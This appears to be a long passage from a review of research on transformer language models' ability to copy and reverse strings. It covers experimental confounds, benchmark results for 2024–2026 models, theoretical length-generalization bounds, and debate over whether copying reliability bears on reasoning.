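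A poor prompt can make a model fail a task it could otherwise do. Veitsman and colleagues tried three prompts for copying and reversal: worked examples alone, examples with a one-sentence rule, and examples with a hint. The choice of prompt made little difference, although wording mattered a great deal when the task was to retrieve a single symbol. Before testing the models on long nonsense text, they checked their prompts on 500 passages from research papers posted in April 2025. Even the smaller models copied every passage without a mistake, so a poor prompt was unlikely to explain errors on the nonsense text.

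Prompts and scoring programs can also conflict. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the input had spaces between its letters, but the model was instructed not to add spaces inside the sequence. The scoring program ignored spaces, so it accepted either form. However, a model that left them out would have had to write its letters in merged tokens, which the spaces were meant to prevent. The program also kept every a and b in the reply, so a perfect copy that began with "Certainly" would have counted as wrong because of the extra a.

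Random sampling of tokens can also cause errors. Many products draw each token according to the model's probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable one. With sampling, a model that gives the right symbol a probability of 99.9 percent at every step would make at least one error in most copies of 1,000-symbol strings. It would make none if it always chose the most probable symbol. Wen and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both left the sampling settings at their defaults for GPT-5.5, so some of that model's errors may come from sampling.

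If the output limit is too low, the reply is cut off and looks as if the model stopped early. For the spaced letters, Wen and colleagues allowed four tokens per symbol plus 128, or 640 tokens for a string of 128 symbols. That is ample for the copy itself, but hidden reasoning usually counts towards the limit, and a model that spent more than 512 tokens on reasoning would not have had room to finish. The experimenter should record whether each reply ended by itself or reached the limit.

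Hidden reasoning is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. It allows strategies that a model can't use if it has to answer immediately. For example, a model could divide 300 b's into 30 numbered blocks of ten, which would make it much easier to keep its place. The score then measures the strategy as well as the copying. Companies often withhold the reasoning but report its length in tokens, which gives a second measure of difficulty.

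Code tools change the test most. A model that can run code can reverse a string with one line of Python. Unless the program can read the prompt directly, the model still has to copy the string into the code, and a single wrong symbol makes the answer wrong. The reversal test therefore becomes largely a copy test, and the copy test itself gets hardly any easier. Veitsman and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests, wrote code for these tasks unless told not to, so they added a standing instruction that included the sentence "You never generate code."

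### Reversal when the right answer is improbable

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict likely text, which can help or hinder it in a reversal task. Reversing "mat the on sat cat the" gives "the cat sat on the mat", where each word is a natural continuation of the ones before. Reversing "the mat sat cat on the" gives "the on cat sat mat the". The two lists contain the same words and require the same steps, so a general procedure would do equally well on both.

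*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports a reversal test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers gave the models sentences with their words in reverse order and asked for the original order. GPT-4 got 97 percent right when the original sentence was probable but only 53 percent when it was improbable. GPT-3.5 also did better on more probable outputs. GPT-4 therefore did not reverse the words by a rule that ignored their content. The 97 percent may also overstate its skill at reversal, because grammar alone is often enough to put the words of a short sentence in order.

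The same team then tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The four tasks were reversing a sequence of words, decoding a simple cipher, translating from Pig Latin and swapping certain words with their neighbours. The model was more accurate on probable outputs in all four. The gap was large in the cipher task, where accuracy rose from 47 percent for the least probable outputs to 92 percent for the most probable. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens on improbable outputs in every task, but its accuracy on them was still lower.

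Token counts also showed differences that accuracy did not. When McCoy and colleagues asked o1-preview to form acronyms from the first letters of words, it scored 100 percent. It scored 99.9 percent with second letters, a much rarer task, but used far more tokens. When tasks were hard enough, rarity also lowered its accuracy. It sorted words that all began with i into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. String reversal is probably rarer in ordinary text than copying, so a model may do worse at it partly for this reason.

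An experimenter can control for probability by having the model reverse each sentence in two versions, one in normal order and one with its words already reversed. Both versions have the same words and length, but only one of the two outputs is natural. A difference in accuracy would show that the model is sensitive to content, although the difference could come from either reading the unnatural input or writing the unnatural output. Random symbols avoid this problem because no order is much more natural than any other.

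These results describe models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to probability. However, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that two later reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1, still became less accurate at reversal as lists grew longer.

### Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in both directions

Veitsman and colleagues found in 2025 that language models reversed strings less accurately than they copied them, even when the strings were random. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion, each with and without instruction tuning. The strings were 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 symbols long, with 1,500 test strings at each length. Symbols could repeat in some strings but not in others. The researchers stopped at 50 because they had only 62 symbols to draw from, made up of upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits.

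Forward copying was nearly perfect for sequences of up to 50 symbols, even when symbols repeated. Larger models and instruction-tuned models reversed sequences more accurately, but every model was still clearly better at copying than at reversal, whatever the prompt.

The models' near-perfect copying of repeated symbols is consistent with the theory that such copying fails to generalize to strings longer than those in training. Pretraining text probably contains many 50-token passages that occur twice, so this length may well lie within the training range. But because the models copy almost perfectly, a copy test on short random strings is too easy to distinguish them.

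#### Reordering a list of commits

To see whether the gap matters in practice, the researchers used Git, a program that records changes to code. Each change, called a commit, has an identifier, such as a string of seven random digits and letters. The models received a list of 10, 15, 20 or 25 commits, newest first. One task was to list the commits to undo, newest first, which meant copying the list. The other was to list the commits to apply to another version of the code, oldest first, which meant reversing the list.

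The Llama models copied the list almost perfectly but were less accurate when they had to reverse it. The prompts stated which order to use, so the models did not need to know Git's conventions. Unlike string reversal, this task keeps the characters within each line in their original order, so a model has to copy one line forwards and then jump back to the start of the line above it. The result suggests that the difficulty with reversal extends to the order of whole items, though it does not show that the same attention heads are responsible.

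The Qwen models scored 10 percent or less on the Git task, even with only five commits, and the researchers excluded them. These models could copy 500-token passages from research papers, so they probably didn't fail because they were unable to copy. The prompt or the required format may have caused the low scores. A very low score on a practical task can have little to do with the skill the task is meant to test.

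#### Where errors begin in nonsense text

For longer copies, Veitsman and colleagues generated paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as placeholder text. They shuffled the words within sentences and repeated some words and sentences, then cut each paragraph to about 500 tokens. A typical paragraph contained about 70 distinct tokens. Just under half of these were ambiguous, meaning that different tokens followed them at different places in the paragraph.

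The models' mistakes almost always began at an ambiguous token. In one example, a passage ended with "tempora magnam" and a full stop, but the model wrote "magnam velit neque" and continued with a sentence that was not in the original at that point. This error would be expected if the model copied by matching, because "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph.

Hardly any errors began outside the ambiguous tokens, which chance would not explain. Chance would explain only why many errors began at ambiguous tokens, since each of these tokens occurs at least twice and together they probably make up more than half of the text. The same models perfectly copied passages of the same length from research papers, so length alone did not cause the errors. However, the papers differed from the nonsense text in meaning as well as in repetition.

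The researchers wanted to study mistakes that a user might overlook, so they analysed only outputs of roughly the right length and did not report the share of perfect copies. The experiment therefore does not measure how often the models miscopied.

### Frontier models in 2026

Wen and colleagues tested five leading models between 11 and 14 June 2026, and Guo and colleagues published tests of four in October 2026. Their reasoning settings differed:

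| Model | Wen and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | None, and medium |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | Low, and medium |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Not tested |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Off | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | Not tested | Off |

Neither paper mentions giving the models code tools. The scores therefore describe the models answering directly or with limited reasoning, and a product that can run programs on a user's file might do much better. Later versions of the models may also score differently.

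#### Binary strings

Wen and colleagues used recursive-flip strings and imbalanced strings, in which about 95 percent of the symbols were the same. They asked each model to copy 250 strings of each kind, from 128 to 4,095 symbols long. Every model failed on a substantial fraction of them. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50 percent. Every request received a valid response, so technical failures do not explain the low scores.

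Both kinds of string are repetitive, so this test cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of length. A further test on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus kept the length at 1,000 symbols and varied only the repetition. The researchers used repeated-block strings, in which random flips interrupt the repetition. They used 50 strings for each of 16 combinations of block length and flip probability. At every block length, all three models became less accurate as more of the blocks stayed intact.

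A string with few flips contains less information than one with many. With a block of four symbols, a string contains about 145 bits at a flip probability of 2 percent and more than 800 at 25 percent. The models therefore made more errors on strings that a compression program could store in much less space. A shortage of memory would have produced the opposite pattern. The pattern that Wen and colleagues found is what we would expect if the models copy by matching.

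#### Python lists

In the other main test, Wen and colleagues gave the same five models a series of numbers separated by commas and asked for the same numbers as a Python list, as someone who wanted to plot measurements might. The numbers imitated readings from nine kinds of physical signal, such as a pendulum or a train of pulses, rounded to two decimal places. There were 50 series each of 200, 300, 400 and 500 numbers. The models again failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs and did worse on longer ones.

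Every series repeated exactly, with a period of 2 to 10 numbers. A list of 500 numbers with a period of five, for example, contains the same five numbers 100 times. A model can produce the right numbers by repeating the cycle, but it also has to stop after exactly 500. An answer with 495 numbers would score zero, although it would look correct to most readers. The researchers report only exact matches, so the results don't separate wrong numbers from wrong lengths. Real measurements usually contain some noise, which would make the place in the list easier to find, so the scores probably underestimate how well the models would copy real data.

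Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model, which used their 2D-RoPE encoding, on lists of 50 to 150 numbers. It was considerably more accurate on the test lists than any of the five commercial models. The comparison favours the small model because it had trained on examples of the same kind, but it shows that the task requires neither a very large model nor hidden reasoning.

#### Random letters and long runs

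Guo and colleagues compared random strings of lowercase letters with two types of repetitive string. One type consisted of blocks of a repeated letter, with blocks averaging about 100 letters, and the other repeated a single letter throughout. The strings were 30, 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 characters long, with 50 of each type at each length. The models could write up to 20,000 tokens, several times what the longest copy required.

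The models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on the repetitive ones. For strings of 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5's recorded outputs include one that continued far beyond the right length, one that stopped too soon and one that was empty. Of the model's 112 empty replies, 43 were to strings of blocks (17 percent of those strings) and 69 to strings of a single letter (28 percent). Its reasoning was switched off, so the replies cannot have been empty because unfinished reasoning used up the output limit.

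These results help to separate the effect of repetition from that of output probability. Random strings are very improbable text, yet the models copied ones of up to 3,000 letters almost without error. Low probability alone therefore did not make copying unreliable in these models, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 was less reliable at reversing lists of words when the output was improbable. Because the two tasks differ, this does not show that newer models would reverse improbable lists as well as they copy random strings. Probability may still contribute to overruns, because after hundreds of b's another b is more likely than a stop, but it would not explain the copies that ended too soon.

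The near-perfect scores on random strings also make some other explanations less likely. If random choice of tokens or a general loss of accuracy with length had caused most of the errors, scores on the random strings would have been lower too.

#### Contracts, articles and code

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested copying as part of practical tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest of the three commercial models they tried, scored 56 percent on contracts. Besides copying, this task required the model to find the requested clauses in a long contract, decide where each one began and ended, and put them into a prescribed data format, so the low score does not show that it cannot copy ordinary legal prose.

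The three smaller models in the same paper show how much these other demands can matter. The table gives their exact-match accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Contracts, before | Contracts, after | Random strings, before | Random strings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7 | 90.1 | 53.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 96.5 | 67.2 | 90.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2 | 98.6 | 42.8 | 98.0 |

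Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score on contracts by 84 percentage points but its score on random strings by only 2. Difficulty copying long strings therefore did not cause most of its original failures on contracts. They probably came from the choice of clauses or the format. The other two models improved on random strings as well, so the cause of their failures is less clear. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 56 percent could also reflect either difficulty. An experimenter could test this by giving the model only the clause it should have extracted and asking for an exact copy. If it succeeded, the original problem was finding or formatting the clause.

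## From string tasks to general reasoning: which inferences hold

A copying score measures a network's outputs on particular strings, but people often treat it as evidence of something broader. They may conclude that a network that passes has a general procedure or can reason, and that one that fails cannot reason. Some also value copying tests because they think longer reasoning depends on copying. Each of these inferences needs a premise beyond the score.

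### "It passed at every tested length, so it has the general procedure"

A finite test could justify this conclusion if any two different programs had to disagree on some string below a known length. The experimenter could then test every string up to that length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether such a length can be computed from a limit on the size of the programs. The answer depends on how the model rounds its numbers.

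No algorithm can compute how long strings must be to reveal any difference between two C-RASP programs with two or more layers. The same is true of transformers with at least two layers that do not round inside attention. To prove this, Yang and colleagues take any equation in whole numbers, such as x² − 61y² = 1, and construct a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its letters solve the equation. This program differs from one that rejects every string exactly when the equation has a solution, and only on strings long enough to encode one. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive numbers has x = 1,766,319,049, so the two programs would agree on every string of up to a billion symbols.

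Anyone who could compute a sufficient test length could therefore check every string up to that length and find out whether any given equation of this kind has a solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for every such equation. Each program size has a sufficient length, because there are only finitely many programs of that size, but no general method can find it.

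Real hardware rounds every number, including those inside attention. For transformers with this rounding, Yang and colleagues proved that a sufficient test length is computable but can grow exponentially with the size of the model. For example, a one-layer transformer with p-bit numbers can accept exactly those strings that contain at least 2^p a's. At 16 bits, it rejects every string of fewer than 65,536 symbols, so tests on strings that short cannot distinguish it from a transformer that rejects everything.

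#### How many strings a guarantee needs

There are too many strings to test every one up to a given length in practice, so Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) asked in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* what a random sample can guarantee. They studied transformers that round every number and have no positional encoding. If two of these transformers give the same outputs on every string up to a certain length C, they give the same outputs on all strings. The proof represents the comparison as a machine that never returns to a state once it has left it. C is at least as long as the machine's longest chain of states, so strings up to length C can reach every state that longer strings can reach.

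Below C, there is no guarantee. Just above it, a guarantee exists but needs an enormous sample, because few random strings get through the whole chain. With an alphabet of s symbols and strings of up to K symbols, the required number of training examples is proportional to

1 / P(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C)

where Bin(K, 1/s) is the number of successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. Suppose C is 100 and the strings are binary. At K = 100, the guarantee needs about 10^30 times as many examples as it would if every string were informative. At K = 150 the factor is about 37,000, and at K = 200 it is about 2. Longer strings can therefore be far more useful than more strings.

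The real value of C may be very large. Henry and colleagues show that, in the worst case, C must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers and to the number of values the arithmetic can represent (about 65,000 at 16 bits). Their guarantee also limits only the error rate on random strings, so a network could satisfy it and still fail on every long run of a single letter.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to test regular strings as well. It studies one-layer C-RASP programs and a restricted form of C-RASP that corresponds to transformers with rounding throughout. If two programs of either kind differ, they differ on at least one string with a short compressed description, such as "a 1,000 times, then b". The string may be exponentially long, but its description grows only polynomially with the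 size of the programs.

This result reduces the number of examples known to be sufficient, though the number can still be exponential. Zetzsche and colleagues use it to explain a mismatch between theory and experiment. For any fixed k, a C-RASP program can check whether a string contains an even number of a's and no more than k of them, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalize on this task. In experiments, they fail even when k is 50. The new bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with k for this task, but only polynomially for the task of checking whether there are more than k a's. A task can therefore be learnable in theory but require an infeasible amount of training data.

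#### What "any length" can mean

These guarantees all assume that some model in the class performs the task perfectly at every length. For copying arbitrary strings, no such model exists. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, show why by counting. If a model always picks the most probable token, its output depends only on its input, so it cannot produce more different outputs than the number of inputs it can tell apart. Suppose the prompt consists of m vectors of d numbers, each between −r and r, and the model cannot distinguish numbers that differ by less than about ε. It can then produce at most

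(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different outputs. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n outputs of length n, so some of them are out of reach once

n > m · d ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

They tested this by freezing language models and adjusting only a few prompt vectors until the model produced a chosen text. The longest text the models could usually produce this way grew in proportion to the number of vectors, as predicted, but it was only about one-eleventh to one-fifth of the maximum length given by their most refined estimates.

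This limit does not restrict ordinary copying, because the prompt contains the whole string and so grows with the output. If each vector has 1,000 numbers, each number has 65,536 distinguishable values, and the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, the limit is 1,000 output tokens per prompt vector.

A further theorem covers prompts of any length. It assumes that a model cannot distinguish two prompts whose vectors have nearly the same overall distribution, even if one prompt is much longer. Under this assumption, any fixed transformer can produce only finitely many outputs, so beyond some length it cannot copy most strings. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not trivial but show that a weaker one is enough. The theorem's bound on that length is too loose to be useful. For a model with 1,000 dimensions, the guarantee that some strings are out of reach begins only above 10^690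 tokens, even with extremely coarse rounding. The actual limit may be much lower.

Meyer and colleagues also fine-tuned language models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, and accuracy fell abruptly beyond a length that varied from model to model. They attribute this to the limit on outputs. Training is a more likely cause, because other transformers with finite precision have copied strings 20 or even 100 times as long as those they trained on.

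"Any length" therefore has to mean any length up to a stated maximum. Guo and colleagues choose a maximum N and require a single set of weights to copy every string of up to N symbols and then stop. The model may grow with N. This definition is a compromise, because copying would be trivial if each length could have its own network and impossible if one network had to handle every length with no maximum. In their construction, the width grows more slowly than log N and the number of bits only as log log N, so the network cannot be a table of stored strings.

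The limit is similar to that of an ordinary program, which copies correctly until the computer runs out of memory. But the same program will work on a computer with more memory, while a transformer built for N symbols may need more attention heads and new training to handle 2N.

Knowing the network's method can partly make up for a limited test. For example, an experimenter who knows the periods in Guo and colleagues' networks can predict their limit at 5,005 letters without testing that length. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that a model generalizes beyond its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. They trained a small network on points from the curve y = x², and its output consisted of straight segments that were close to the curve but met it only at isolated points. In copying, a small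 numerical error does no harm if the right symbol still gets the highest score, so it matters more whether errors grow with length.

### "It can copy and reverse, so it can reason"

In copying and reversal, a fixed rule determines where to find the one right symbol at each step, so neither task requires search, inference or a choice of method. To find three numbers in the list 8 3 6 1 that add up to 15, however, a solver has to try combinations or find a way to rule some out. A network could copy the list perfectly and still be unable to do this.

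Very simple systems, including the Neural GPU and a single line of code, can pass both the copy and reversal tests, so passing them does not by itself show that a system can reason.

Researchers can also design a network around the task, as they did with 2D-RoPE and VO-rotation. A high score then reflects the designers' analysis of copying as well as what the network learned. Rocha and colleagues claim more broadly that every known architectural fix of this kind works only because a person supplied the right structure. Wen and colleagues' Auto-2D-RoPE is a partial counterexample because it learns how to assign rows and columns, though its designers still chose to use rows and columns.

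Success on a copy task is more plausible as evidence of one component of reasoning than of reasoning in general. Reasoning often involves applying a rule to something new, and a network that copies symbols it has never had to copy before shows some ability to do that. But the network may still be unable to decide which rule a problem calls for.

Success on an isolated test may not carry over to the middle of a longer problem either. *RecaLLM* (2026) tests whether language models can retrieve a value from their prompt when the prompt states which key to look up, and when they must solve a mathematics problem to find the key. All the models tested retrieved the value much less accurately after reasoning, although they still solved the mathematics well. The paper suggests that the related text a model writes while reasoning distracts it from the original text. A model's score on a plain copy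 test may therefore overestimate how accurately it copies while working on something else.

### "It fails to copy, so it cannot reason"

Wen and colleagues contrast leading models' failures at copying with their gold-medal performance in olympiad mathematics. They call copying "arguably a fundamental capability that any intelligent agent should possess". The contrast had grown much larger by the end of 2026.

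On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and also covers the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's standard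 axioms.

A month earlier, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had also proved a weaker statement, and human experts had already worked through that proof.

Expert guidance at every step cannot explain all of the new mathematics. Alpöge guided Claude through months of work, so a human expert may have done the reasoning in that case. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

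The comparison with copying uses different models from the same year. Wen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 in June, five months before Alpöge published. The retrieval experiment in *RecaLLM* is smaller but better controlled, because the same models solved the mathematics and then retrieved the wrong values. Together, these results are strong evidence that a model can reason well without copying reliably.

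A model that makes copying errors can still do research mathematics, partly because mathematicians can check its proofs. If it miscopies a symbol in Lean and the mistake breaks the argument, the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again. But a wrong symbol in a copied configuration file may go unnoticed, so the copying failures are a good reason to check long outputs, even from a model that can do research mathematics.

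#### Lacking a rule and making slips

People can also know how to copy and still do it badly. Someone asked to write the letter b exactly 300 times will probably lose count, even though they understand the task. They would do better if they numbered the letters. Their mistakes show that they need a better way to keep their place, and are no evidence that they can't reason.

Leading language models copy long random strings more reliably than long runs of one letter, and people would probably find the runs harder to keep track of too. This pattern is evidence about how the models keep their place in a string, but it doesn't show that they haven't learned the rule.

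A model may "have the rule" in the sense that it can explain how to copy a string or write a correct program for it, but still lack a general copying procedure in the computation that produces its next token. Some of Veitsman and colleagues' models wrote code for these tasks unless told not to. Such models can evidently express a rule, but a copy test without code doesn't measure that ability.

An experimenter can investigate the cause of a model's errors by giving it an aid that doesn't contain the answer, such as the option of numbering the symbols as it writes. If the errors disappear, the model had learned what to do but could not reliably keep track of its position. If they remain, several explanations are still possible, including mistakes in the numbering.

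### "Copying matters because longer reasoning depends on it"

A model that solves a problem in many steps has to carry information from one step to the next, often by writing it out again. If the model miscopies something, every later step may be wrong even if the reasoning is sound.

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, developed a method of reasoning based almost entirely on copying. They started from the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time, may change it, and moves one place left or right. Very little changes at each step, so the new tape is almost a copy of the old one. A Turing Program is the written record of such a process, and each entry copies the previous one with a few small edits. A simplified version for 54 + 37 looks like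 this:

| Step | Digits left to add | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 54 + 37 | 0 | |
| 1 | 5 + 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 91 |

At each step, the network removes the last digit of each number, adds the two digits, and updates the carry and the answer. It copies everything else. Because any algorithm can run on a Turing machine, the same format can in principle describe any algorithm.

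Hou and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with 150 million weights to write these programs. They used Hard-ALiBi, the positional encoding that had worked best for copying random strings. The networks generalized well to longer problems:

| Task | Longest in training | Tested at | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiply by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
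| Multiply by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fit a linear model by gradient descent | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |
| Carry out a series of calculations | 50 calculations | 80 calculations | over 97% |

For the linear model, an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.02 of the right value. In the other tasks, it had to match exactly.

These scores require very reliable copying. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 100 steps, so if errors are independent, a final accuracy of 98 percent means each step is right about 99.98 percent of the time. Networks that used other positional encodings generalized less well, and so did networks that had to give the answer directly. This supports the idea that copying ability was important, though Hard-ALiBi may also have helped in other ways.

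Hou and colleagues then trained transformers on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The networks predicted the next tape almost perfectly, even for tapes two to three times as long as those in training. But they predicted only one step, so the test did not show whether errors would build up over a complete run. The researchers also acknowledge that accuracy sometimes dropped soon after problems exceeded the training length.

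Their theoretical result has a further restriction. They construct a program in RASP, the language for describing transformers, that simulates a Turing machine by matching runs of n symbols. The program works only if no such run occurs twice in the input or in anything the machine writes. Many useful computations break this condition, for example by filling part of the tape with zeros.

#### Why written steps may not generalize

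Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, object that this restriction prevents Turing Programs from covering every computation. They identify two barriers to longer step-by-step reasoning: copying arbitrary strings repeatedly, and retrieving the latest value of something that has changed several times, which is hard because the older values remain in the text.

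Earlier proofs showed that suitable weights exist for a transformer that writes out intermediate steps to simulate any Turing machine, but not that a network can learn those weights from short examples and then handle longer ones. Kraus and colleagues prove that, with standard positional encodings and a fixed alphabet, written steps that have a C-RASP program can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A circuit can solve such a problem in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Many researchers believe this class excludes some simple-looking tasks, such as tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Under the idealized learning model behind C-RASP, a transformer trained on written solutions to a problem outside the class will therefore fail at some greater lengths. As with the earlier C-RASP results, this doesn't rule out generalization to twice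 the training length.

#### Labels and tools

Kraus and colleagues also show how to remove both barriers. They give every place on the tape a unique label, so the model can find a symbol by its label even if the same symbol occurs many times. The model also records each change as an old value and a new one, without copying the rest of the tape. Suppose place 7 starts with 0, and its recorded changes are 0 to 1, 1 to 0, and 0 to 1. There are two changes from 0 to 1 and only one back, so the model can infer that the current value is 1 without finding the latest entry.

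Under an idealized learning model, transformers with an unlimited supply of labels can provably learn to simulate any Turing machine and generalize to longer problems. A real model has a limited context window, so it needs only a limited number of labels.

Their experiments support the method. Small transformers trained on inputs of up to 30 symbols learned to determine whether a binary string has an even number of 1s, and generalized to 60 symbols when they recorded changes. When tracking five objects, models with labels performed well up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved performance further. These results come from the best three training runs for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so they show what training can achieve rather than what it usually does. Labels also generally helped three existing language models, with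 7 to 70 billion weights, when the prompt demonstrated the method.

This is a good reply to the claim that longer reasoning depends on copying, but its weakness is that the input in the theoretical construction already has labels. A model given 300 identical letters without labels has to copy the string and number each letter itself, and it could still lose its place or fail to stop at the end. An ordinary program could add the labels without error before the model reads the text.

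Tools can also do the copying. When the model in *RecaLLM* begins quoting from its context, the system allows only tokens that reproduce the source word for word. After training on contexts of up to 10,000 tokens, the system improved results on contexts of up to 128,000. The restriction prevents misquotation, but the model still has to choose the right passage and where to end the quotation. If similar passages occur several times, an exact quotation may come from the wrong one.

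Models seem to need little help of this kind for some long reasoning. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests sixteen open-weight models on chains of up to 128 steps and reports that length alone did not cause early failure. At 128 steps, gpt-oss:20b got every valid trial right, phi4-reasoning:plus scored 95 percent, and deepseek-r1:14b scored 85 percent. Each model had only about 20 trials, so even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate above 10 percent. The results are still evidence against the idea that every long chain soon breaks down. A chain that carries forward one short fact at each step requires much less copying than a Turing Program that rewrites hundreds of digits.

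How much reasoning depends on copying therefore varies with how the model records its work. An experimenter could measure this by running the same Turing machine on two tapes of equal length, one random and one with long runs of a single symbol. Hou and colleagues used random tapes, which are easier for a network that copies by matching. If a network followed the machine's rules correctly on both tapes but miscopied the repetitive one, copying would be causing its failures, and adding labels to the tape should remove most of those failures.
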